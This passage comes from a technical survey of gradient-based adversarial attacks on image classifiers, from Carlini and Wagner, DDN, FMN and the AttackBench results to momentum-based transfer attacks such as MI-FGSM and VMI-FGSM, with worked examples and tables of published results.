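An outer binary search lowers c after the attack succeeds and raises it after the attack fails. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger.

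The other norms needed changes to the objective. The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of δ, so gradient descent shrinks one entry while another grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise the total amount by which entries exceed a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever every entry is below it. For the l0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, they run the l2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freeze the pixel that contributes least to the attack.

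Carlini and Wagner's attacks found smaller perturbations than earlier methods in almost every case, though their lead over I-FGSM in the l-infinity norm was small. With random targets on CIFAR-10, their perturbations averaged 0.013, compared with 0.014 for I-FGSM when a search was used to find the smallest ε at which it worked.

### The end of defensive distillation

The attack became famous for defeating defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence trains a network whose scores are divided by a temperature T before they become probabilities. It then labels the training images with that network's probabilities and trains a second network with the same architecture on those labels, at the same temperature. The second network classifies new images with T = 1.

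Training at T = 100 makes the network produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute scores for each image and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At T = 1 the scores are no longer scaled down, so a wrong label that scores 500 below the top label gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy also rounds to zero, so the L-BFGS attack stops where it started.

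Defensive distillation did not remove adversarial examples. Dividing the network's scores by the distillation temperature T, as in training, or switching to the margin loss was enough to make the L-BFGS attack work. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms, though the changes had to be somewhat larger. With random targets, the average l2 distance was 2.2 on MNIST, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary network, and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.33. FGSM still mostly failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

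### What c means

In constrained optimisation, a Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective worsens as a constraint tightens. The constant c plays this role in the penalised attacks.

In the two-pixel classifier, lowering z by m takes a perturbation with a squared length of at least m²/25. At m = 0.7, this minimum grows at a rate of 2 · 0.7/25 = 0.056 per unit of m, so the multiplier is 0.056. Minimising ‖δ‖₂² + 0.056·z gives −0.028 · (4, −3), the same perturbation as before. The L-BFGS attack needed c = 8.93, but there c multiplied the size and the loss was cross-entropy. Dividing that objective by 8.93 leaves a weight of 0.112 on the cross-entropy. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to z is one half at the boundary, so the equivalent weight on z there is 0.056.

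The fixed-budget problem also has a multiplier, which is the rate at which z falls as the squared budget grows. At ε = 0.14 it is about 17.9, or 1/0.056. The two problems therefore describe the same set of best trade-offs, and an attacker chooses a trade-off by setting either ε or c. Cinà and colleagues describe this set as a Pareto frontier, where neither the perturbation size nor the loss can improve unless the other gets worse.

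The match can fail when the problem isn't convex. The frontier can be drawn as a curve, with size on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical. A perfect fixed-budget solver finds the lowest loss at a given size, so it can reach any point on the curve. A penalty solver in effect slides a straight line, with a slope set by c, up from below until it touches the curve. If the curve bulges upwards, the line touches it only on either side of the bulge, and no value of c reaches the points in between. This is why the L-BFGS search skipped the perturbation of length 1 in the earlier example with lengths 0, 1 and 2.

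Carlini and Wagner say that some c always makes the penalised problem match the original one. Their margin loss largely justifies this claim, because with κ = 0 it is zero for every successful perturbation, so going further past the boundary doesn't reduce it. In the example, the target losses were 1.1, 0.65 and 0.1, and the classifier's answer changed once the loss fell below 0.69. Counting only the excess over 0.69 makes these losses 0.41, 0 and 0. The perturbation of length 1 then minimises the penalised objective for every c above about 2.5, where c multiplies the loss. In the two-pixel classifier, every c above 0.056 gives the exact solution.

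A perfect optimiser could therefore use any large c, provided that the loss doesn't flatten out at the boundary. With gradient descent, a large c makes the first steps head for the target label regardless of the size of the perturbation, and the attack may settle at a poor local minimum. With this loss, the search over c is needed mostly to make up for this weakness in gradient descent.

### DDN and FMN: adjusting the size directly

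The search is expensive partly because the right c differs so much between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best values on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Their attack, DDN, has no penalty. It uses the gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation and sets its length ε by a simple rule:

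δ ← δ + α·∇J/‖∇J‖₂

ε ← (1 − γ)·ε if the last image fooled the model, and (1 + γ)·ε if it did not

δ ← ε·δ/‖δ‖₂

DDN then clips the image to the valid range and rounds it to whole brightness levels. It starts with ε = 1 and γ = 0.05, and α shrinks from 1 to 0.01 during the attack. With this γ, a hundred successes in a row would shrink ε to about 0.006, roughly equal to changing one pixel by 1.5 brightness levels.

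In the two-pixel classifier the direction is right from the first step, so DDN only has to find the length. If we ignore the valid pixel range, ε rises to 1.05 and then falls by 5% per step, reaching 0.142 at step 40. The next cut takes it below 0.14 and the attack fails, so ε rises again. A cut followed by a rise multiplies ε by 0.95 · 1.05 = 0.9975, so the attack approaches the boundary gradually. By step 50 it has found a successful perturbation of length 0.1403.

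DDN uses cross-entropy without the difficulties that Carlini and Wagner met, because it discards the length of the gradient and grows or shrinks ε based only on the predicted label. The table shows the average l2 distance over successful untargeted attacks, with the number of gradients per image on ImageNet.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full search | 1.396 | 0.154 | 0.469 | 21,309 |
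| Carlini and Wagner, up to 100 steps, fixed c | 1.592 | 0.173 | 0.986 | 48 |
| DeepFool | 1.969 | 0.180 | 0.380 | 41 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 100 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 1,000 |

DDN with 100 steps took under ten minutes to attack a thousand ImageNet images, while the full Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours. DeepFool succeeded on only 75% of MNIST images, though it looks competitive on ImageNet. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, DeepFool left accuracy at 93.1% with an l2 budget of 1.5, while DDN reduced it to 69.9%.

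These numbers also differ from those that Carlini and Wagner reported. Using their own version of DeepFool, they measured average distances of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, whereas Rony and colleagues got 0.180 and 0.380 with a version from a public library. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, the distance was 0.32 in their own tests and 0.469 in Rony and colleagues' tests. The test images differed, but in both papers the competing attack did worse than it could have.

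Because DDN is fast, Rony and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training. Their MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy under attacks within an l2 budget of 1.5, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 67.3%. The comparison favours DDN because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against l-infinity attacks.

DDN works only for the l2 norm. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms with an attack called FMN. Let h now be the correct label's score minus the highest wrong score. FMN first updates the budget:

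- If no step has fooled the model yet, ε ← ‖δ‖ + h/‖∇h‖, with the dual norm for ∇h.
- If an earlier step fooled the model but the current image doesn't, ε ← (1 + γ)·ε.
- If the current image fools the model, ε ← (1 − γ)·ε, or the smallest successful size so far if that is lower.

It then updates the perturbation:

δ ← Π(δ − α·∇h/‖∇h‖₂)

where Π projects onto the budget ε, and clips the image to the valid range. Both γ and α shrink as the attack goes on.

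FMN's first rule sets ε to DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary, so in the two-pixel example it has the right budget from the first step. DDN stretches or shrinks δ to exactly ε, but FMN only shortens δ when it is too long. According to Pintor and colleagues, constant rescaling works badly with norms other than l2 because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby points. FMN also keeps the direction of the raw gradient in every norm, so it takes no sign step even for l-infinity. Its median l-infinity perturbations on three robust CIFAR-10 models were still no larger than those of its best rival.

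FMN's clearest advantage is that it needs little tuning. Pintor and colleagues compared its median l1 distance with those of FAB and BB on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. BB, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. With the best settings for each image, the median was 2.95 for FMN, 3.08 for FAB and 5.81 for BB. With the same settings for all images, it rose to 4.18 for FMN, 49.8 for BB and 225.7 for FAB. Mura and colleagues later changed FMN to begin with no limit on ε, so that the first steps can explore the loss freely.

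### FAB, ALMA and σ-zero

Three more attacks avoid the search over c in other ways. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, which corrects DeepFool's tendency to drift away from the original image. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearised boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. After each success, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original. FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant doesn't change its result, so in principle the inflated scores of a distilled network would not disrupt it.

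ALMA, introduced by Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight during the attack. It raises the weight while the model is still right and lowers it once the model is wrong, so that the weight tends towards the Lagrange multiplier. Textbook augmented Lagrangian methods solve a whole optimisation problem between weight updates. This was too slow here, so ALMA updates the weight and the perturbation together. Because the weight then tends to fluctuate, ALMA smooths it with a running average. On one MNIST image, the smoothing reduced the final l2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA needs no projection onto a budget, so it also works with measures of perceived colour difference.

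σ-zero looks for the fewest changed values. The l0 norm is a count and has no useful gradient, so Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ = 0.001. A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero, and raises the threshold after a success and lowers it after a failure. The objective still adds a size term to a loss, but with a fixed weight. The loss is a margin loss whose gradient vanishes once the model is wrong, so the attack alternates between fooling the model and removing changes.

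### Comparing the three older objectives

Most of these papers change the loss, the optimiser and the handling of perturbation size at once. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, isolated the objective functions of the L-BFGS attack, I-FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack, and compared them on ImageNet. Cross-entropy allowed faster optimisation than the margin loss, but it restricted the space the attack could search. Taking the sign of its gradient made the optimisation less precise and restricted the space further.

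For perturbations of equal size, I-FGSM needed more iterations than either of the other attacks. Optimising the Carlini and Wagner loss was not much slower than running the other attacks, although people often criticise the Carlini and Wagner attack as slow. This suggests that its long running time comes mainly from repeatedly searching over the constant c.

The sign step's disadvantage depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. If a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, most of a sign step's l2 length comes from changing pixels that hardly matter.

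### AttackBench

By 2024, attackers could choose from dozens of methods, and each new paper had tested its own method under its own conditions. An earlier benchmark, DeepSec, compared 16 attacks at a single budget, and Carlini criticised it for flaws in its code. AttackBench, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, although the counts they give for CIFAR-10 (510) and ImageNet (140) add up to 650.

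Every attack gets at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes together. A wrapper around the model counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and returns the best adversarial example seen so far. Many implementations would otherwise return their last image even when an earlier one was better. The fixed-budget attacks search for the smallest ε at which they succeed, as described earlier.

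To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the model's robust accuracy against the budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They compare this with a best curve, drawn from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. With A for the area under the attack's curve, A* for the area under the best curve, ρ for the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ for the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, the score is

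(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Suppose the clean accuracy is 95%, ε₀ is 2.5, and the area is 1.2 under the attack's curve and 1.0 under the best curve. The score is (0.95 × 2.5 − 1.2)/(0.95 × 2.5 − 1.0), or about 85%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The final ranking averages each attack's scores over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models, some ordinary and some defended.

The table shows the two best attacks for each norm. PDPGD is a primal-dual method, which updates the perturbation and a multiplier in turn. APGDt runs APGD towards several wrong labels and keeps the best result.

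| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| l2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | APGDt, 98.1% |
| l-infinity | APGDt, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGDt, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

The benchmark shares several authors with σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so independent confirmation would be welcome. But APGD and PDPGD, which come from other groups, do as well or better in two of the four norms, so the results don't simply favour the team's own attacks. The scores are also relative to the best curve, which misses a small perturbation if every attack misses it.

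The older attacks did poorly. On CIFAR-10, the two DeepFool implementations among the worst five for the l2 norm scored 40.6% and 32.3%. The better one used only about a quarter of the passes it was allowed, because DeepFool stops as soon as it succeeds. The Carlini and Wagner attack missed the top five in every norm, but it was at a disadvantage because it usually runs 10,000 steps for each value of c, and Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 passes. The ranking shows which attacks work best with a moderate amount of computation, and the order might be different with far more.

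Nearly all the top attacks set the length of each step independently of the gradient's length, either by normalising the gradient or by taking the best step of a given size (a sign step for l-infinity). None of the first-placed attacks uses a constant step size, and only some top attacks use momentum or Adam. Successful attacks share these features, but Cinà and colleagues did not remove them one at a time to measure their effect.

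Two implementations of the same attack could differ more in performance than two different attacks. APGD's original code scored 90.9% for the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, but the version in the ART library scored 26%. The original runs the attack once by default, while the ART version restarts it five times, so it used up its allowed passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. Some versions of FAB and of the Carlini and Wagner attack compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

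Other implementations crash. The original BB code does so unless every image in the batch starts out misclassified. TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes on a batch if any label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's l0 version of FMN crashes during its projection step.

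## Momentum, from 2017: attacking an unseen model through a surrogate

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can attack a surrogate instead and rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the target, an effect Szegedy and colleagues first observed in 2013. Both FGSM and I-FGSM work on a surrogate, but by late 2016 it was unclear which to choose, because I-FGSM fooled the surrogate more often while FGSM's examples did better on other models.

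In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made adversarial examples on one copy of Inception v3, with a budget of 16 brightness levels, and tested them on a second copy with a different random initialisation. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for I-FGSM. The iterated attack that aims for the least likely label fooled the first copy more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of those examples also fooled the second.

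This way of counting exaggerates FGSM's advantage over I-FGSM. FGSM fooled the first copy on fewer images, and these were probably the images on which any model is easiest to fool. Over all 1,000 images, the second copy misclassified 52% of the FGSM examples and 51% of the I-FGSM examples. A clear gap remained in the top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses, with 28% for FGSM and 17% for I-FGSM.

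Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the parameters of one network, much as a model can overfit to its training data. They found the result somewhat reassuring because, although adversarial training had done little against iterated attacks, an attacker without access to the model could not use them effectively.

### MI-FGSM line by line

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, gave the iterated attack a memory of its past gradients. Their attack, MI-FGSM, starts with δ = 0 and g = 0, sets the step size to α = ε/T, and repeats these lines T times:

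1. Compute the surrogate's input gradient, ∇J(x + δ, y).
2. g ← μ·g + ∇J(x + δ, y)/‖∇J(x + δ, y)‖₁
3. δ ← δ + α·sign(g)

The second line divides the gradient by its l1 norm and adds it to the sum of earlier gradients. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Since T steps of size ε/T cannot exceed the budget ε, the attack only needs to clip to the valid pixel range.

I-FGSM and FGSM are special cases of MI-FGSM. With μ = 0, g is the current gradient divided by a positive number, which doesn't change any signs, so the attack is I-FGSM. With T = 1, there are no earlier gradients to add and the single step has size ε, so the attack is FGSM.

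To see what the memory does, suppose an image has two pixels and the attack computes the gradients (0.2, 0.8), (0.3, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.2) in turn, whichever path it takes. The step size is 0.1 and μ = 1.

| Step | Gradient | δ, I-FGSM | Normalised gradient | g | δ, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.75, −0.25) | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.2, 0.2) |
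| 3 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.3, −0.1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.45, 0.05) | (0.3, 0.3) |

I-FGSM reverses the direction in which it changes the second pixel as soon as that pixel's gradient becomes negative. MI-FGSM keeps changing it in the original direction, because the large positive entry from the first step still outweighs the two negative ones. In a real attack, the two methods would be at different points after the second step, so they would compute different gradients from then on.

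Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because its size varies from step to step. With cross-entropy, the gradient in the two-pixel classifier is about 11,000 times as large at the decision boundary as at a point where z = 10, so without normalisation the last few gradients would outweigh all the earlier ones. In the worked case the later gradients are smaller, so normalising gives them more weight. One more gradient of (0.2, −0.2) would make the second entry of g negative, whereas without normalisation it would take three.

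With μ = 1, every normalised gradient counts equally. Smaller values give older gradients less weight than newer ones, and larger values give them more. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that the attack transferred best at around 1.

For an l2 budget, they replace the third line with

δ ← δ + α·g/‖g‖₂

which keeps the relative sizes of the entries of g. In the worked case, the third step would then be about (0.1, 0.003), almost entirely on the first pixel. The targeted version computes the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants, and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

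### Heavy-ball momentum, Signum and Adam

Momentum in optimisation goes back to the heavy-ball method, which Boris Polyak published in 1964. The search keeps part of its last movement, as a rolling ball would:

δ ← δ + α·∇J(x + δ, y) + β·(the last change in δ)

The heavy-ball method carries displacements forward and keeps their sizes. With the same three gradients, α = 0.1 and β = 1, it moves by (0.02, 0.08), then (0.05, 0.07), then (0.07, 0.05), and ends at (0.14, 0.20). If the gradient stays the same, the moves get longer, and with β = 0.9 they approach ten times the length of a plain gradient step. MI-FGSM can't speed up in this way because a pixel moves by α however large its entry of g becomes, so momentum affects only the direction.

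Momentum also makes the attack slower to reverse direction. On the one-pixel image whose loss peaks at 0.3ε, with four steps and μ = 1, MI-FGSM moves to 0.25ε, 0.5ε and 0.75ε. At the fourth step, g is the sum of two positive and two negative gradients of equal weight, so it is zero and the perturbation stays at 0.75ε. I-FGSM ends at 0.5ε, closer to the peak. In this example, momentum results in a lower surrogate loss and a larger perturbation.

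MI-FGSM most closely resembles Signum, an optimiser for training networks. Signum keeps a running average of the gradients, m ← β·m + (1 − β)·(gradient), and moves every weight by the same amount, against the sign of its entry in m. If μ = β < 1, this is the MI-FGSM update with the opposite sign and without the normalisation, because the factor 1 − β rescales the whole average and so never changes the sign of an entry.

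Adam also reduces to this update when an attack takes the sign, because Adam divides each entry of its averaged gradient by a positive number, which leaves the signs unchanged. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dropped the sign for this reason in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*. Their version, which also shrinks its steps over time, fooled Inception v4 with 60.7% of the examples made on Inception v3, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM.

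### The 2017 results

Dong and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classified correctly, and made adversarial examples on Inception v3, changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each took ten steps. The table shows how often each model misclassified the altered images. The last two columns show models trained with ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues designed to resist transferred attacks.

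| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception v3 | Defended Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 15.1% | 7.8% |

MI-FGSM fooled the surrogate about as often as I-FGSM did, and it fooled the undefended targets far more often than either older attack. An attacker no longer had to choose between fooling the surrogate and fooling the target. The defended models still classified most of the examples correctly.

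FGSM did not always transfer better than I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues used each of four undefended models as a surrogate for attacking the other three. FGSM transferred better in ten of these twelve pairings, and I-FGSM did better in the other two, both of which had Inception v3 as the target.

### Several surrogates at once

An example that fools several models is more likely to fool another one. To attack K surrogates together, Dong and colleagues average the networks' scores, Z:

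Z(x) = w₁·Z₁(x) + w₂·Z₂(x) + … + w_K·Z_K(x)

The weights w add up to 1. The attack then computes the cross-entropy from the combined scores and runs MI-FGSM as before. Averaging the scores worked better on every held-out model than averaging the models' probabilities or losses. When MI-FGSM used the other three undefended networks to attack Inception v3, it succeeded 87.9% of the time with averaged scores, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

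The chain rule suggests why. Take two models with two labels each, and let z be the correct label's lead over the wrong one. Suppose z = 6 for the first model and z = 0 for the second. If the attack averages the losses, each model's gradient is weighted by the probability that model gives the wrong label, which is 0.0025 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first model therefore has little effect on the attack, even though the attack has yet to fool it. If the attack averages the scores, the combined lead is 3 and both gradients get the same weight.

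Using several surrogates also removes the original puzzle. The table gives success rates on a model left out of the ensemble. For the first four rows, the ensemble contained the other three undefended models, and for the last two, it contained six models, some of them defended.

| Held-out target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
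| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |
| Defended Inception v3 | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Defended Inception ResNet v2 | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

I-FGSM now beats FGSM on every target, as expected if iterated attacks overfit, because a close fit does less harm when the attack is fitted to more models. However, the results on defended targets rely on the generous assumption that the attacker already has other models with the same kind of defence.

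MI-FGSM also did well against defences that its designers had not chosen, in a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how entrants submitted attacks or defences and the organisers ran the attacks' images through all the defences. The contest used 5,000 images and perturbation budgets from 4 to 16 brightness levels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, the entries included 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks.

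MI-FGSM won both attack contests. The untargeted entry averaged the scores of eight models, four of which had no adversarial training, and took ten steps with μ = 1. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested this configuration against three of the top defences and three of the organisers' baseline models. It succeeded 66.4% of the time on average. Randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient raised the average to 73.0%. Without momentum, this random resizing did about as well as momentum alone.

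### Looking ahead: NI-FGSM

The heavy-ball method computes the gradient at the current point, although its momentum is about to carry it elsewhere. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (1983) first moves to where the momentum leads and computes the gradient there. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added this look-ahead to MI-FGSM and named the result NI-FGSM:

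1. u ← x + δ + α·μ·g
2. g ← μ·g + ∇J(u, y)/‖∇J(u, y)‖₁
3. δ ← δ + α·sign(g), with clipping

As written, the first line barely changes the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, and the absolute values of the entries in a gradient with l1 norm 1 add up to 1. Even after ten steps, the entries of g average less than 0.00004 in size. With α at 1.6 brightness levels, the look-ahead shifts a typical pixel by less than a ten-thousandth of a level. NI-FGSM's clear gains suggest that the experiments used a different scale, perhaps dividing by the average absolute entry instead of the sum. Dividing by the average would not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of g, but it would make the look-ahead 268,203 times as long.

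Lin and colleagues report that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM after the same number of steps. They got a larger improvement from averaging the gradient over five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. This raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%. They justify the method by showing that the loss stays almost the same when they multiply the pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3, although the darkest copy, at 0.0625, falls outside that range.

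### Looking around: VMI-FGSM

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM use only gradients from points on or just ahead of the attack's own path. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also sample the surrounding region. VMI-FGSM starts with v = 0 and repeats

1. g ← μ·g + (∇J(x + δ, y) + v)/‖∇J(x + δ, y) + v‖₁
2. v ← (the average of ∇J(x + δ + r, y) over N random shifts r) − ∇J(x + δ, y)
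3. δ ← δ + α·sign(g)

Each entry of r is a random number between −βε and βε. Wang and He use N = 20 and β = 1.5, so with a budget of 16 levels the samples can differ from the current image by up to 24 levels. With β = 0, every sample equals the current image, v is zero, and the attack is MI-FGSM.

The term v, which Wang and He call the gradient variance, is a difference between two gradients, not a statistical variance. Adding v to the current gradient gives approximately the average of the nearby gradients. The result would be exact if v were computed at the current point, but it comes from the previous step. An average of nearby gradients is the gradient of a blurred loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. Blurring flattens narrow peaks more than broad ones.

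The table compares the attacks on examples made on Inception v3. VNI-FGSM adds the same correction to NI-FGSM.

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 43.6% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.7% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 71.7% | 60.2% | 32.8% |
| VNI-FGSM | 76.5% | 66.0% | 35.0% |

Looking ahead helped on the undefended models but hardly at all on the defended one. Sampling the neighbourhood helped on all of them but took much more computation. VMI-FGSM needs 210 gradients per image, or 21 per step, while MI-FGSM needs ten per image. Wang and He found that transfer improved only slowly beyond 20 samples.

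Combining these methods eventually broke most of the defences in these tests. VNI-FGSM, with an ensemble of four surrogates and three kinds of input transformation, had an average success rate of 90.1% against nine defences. The best earlier combination, which used MI-FGSM, had reached 85.1%. One of the nine defences, the denoiser that won the 2017 defence contest, failed on 94.7% of the images.

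### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues introduced momentum to steady the attack's direction and help it escape poor local maxima. They compared making an adversarial example to training a model, with the image corresponding to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and an unseen target to the test data. I-FGSM climbs greedily to the nearest maximum, which may exist only on the surrogate. They argued that momentum makes an example more likely to pass over such maxima.

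They tested this by varying the number of steps from 1 to 10. I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. This supports the comparison with overfitting, as does the reversal between FGSM and I-FGSM with several surrogates. It gives less support to the idea that momentum helps by escaping poor local maxima, because a maximum that transfers poorly can still be excellent on the surrogate. I-FGSM already fooled the surrogate every time, and the test did not show that momentum found a higher loss there.

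Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, cast doubt on the simple form of the escape account. They took more, smaller steps over the same distance, which usually strengthens an attack on the surrogate itself. Transfer fell steadily for MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM but barely changed for VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM. Yang and colleagues say that oscillation traps the attack in bad local maxima, but overfitting to the surrogate would explain the fall just as well. In either case, an attacker can't match VMI-FGSM by running MI-FGSM for more steps until it uses the same number of gradients, 210.

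Dong and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM kept a steadier direction than I-FGSM. They note that a steadier attack produces a perturbation with a larger l2 norm under the same l-infinity budget, because pixels travel furthest when their steps all have the same sign. This larger norm could account for part of the benefit of momentum.

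The length of a perturbation affects how well it transfers, as Szegedy and colleagues had shown by scaling theirs up. Length may also explain why attacks with random starts transfer badly. In tests by Yin and colleagues, PGD, which starts at a random point, fooled Inception v4 18.9% of the time, while I-FGSM, which starts at the original image, fooled it 27.5% of the time. If a pixel starts at a random point in its range and takes steps that add up to ε in one direction, it ends on average 0.75ε from its original value, while the same steps in I-FGSM move it the full ε.

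But length can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM makes the longest perturbations and still transfers worse than MI-FGSM. MI-FGM, the l2 form of MI-FGSM, beat the same attack without momentum by 89.7% to 65.3% on a held-out Inception v3. This result doesn't show how much length matters, because both attacks took steps of length ε/T, so the one with the steadier direction again moved further from the clean image. A direct test would rescale both perturbations to the same length before trying them on the target.

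A third explanation is that the maximum's shape affects transfer. At a flat maximum, the loss stays high under small changes to the model or image, so an example there might survive a change of model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) defines flatness by small changes to the model's parameters, and adds the condition that an attack must not give up too much loss to achieve it. Most attacks of this kind measure flatness by changing the image instead. RAP, for example, maximises the lowest loss within a small region around the perturbed image.

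*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves an upper bound on how badly an adversarial example performs, on average, against a family of target models. The bound depends on the example's worst performance on the surrogates within a small neighbourhood, plus terms for the mismatch between surrogates and targets, the size of the region considered and the limited number of surrogates. Flatness therefore helps only if the mismatch is small, which may be why flatness-seeking attacks also benefit from varied surrogates.

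The experimental evidence that flatness helps transfer comes from attacks that seek it directly. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises large gradients around the adversarial example. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) introduced MEF, which samples the worst parts of the neighbourhood. Both attacks transfer very well, but both papers list the lack of a theory connecting flatness with transfer as a limitation. Their success doesn't show that momentum works by finding flat maxima, because MI-FGSM only adds up gradients along its own path. Testing that would require measuring the flatness of the end points with and without momentum.

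Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, propose a different mechanism. They divide the perturbation into regions and ask how much the regions depend on one another. Let v(S) be the rise in loss when the attacker perturbs only the regions in a set S. The interaction between regions a and b is the average, over sets S of other regions, of

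v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

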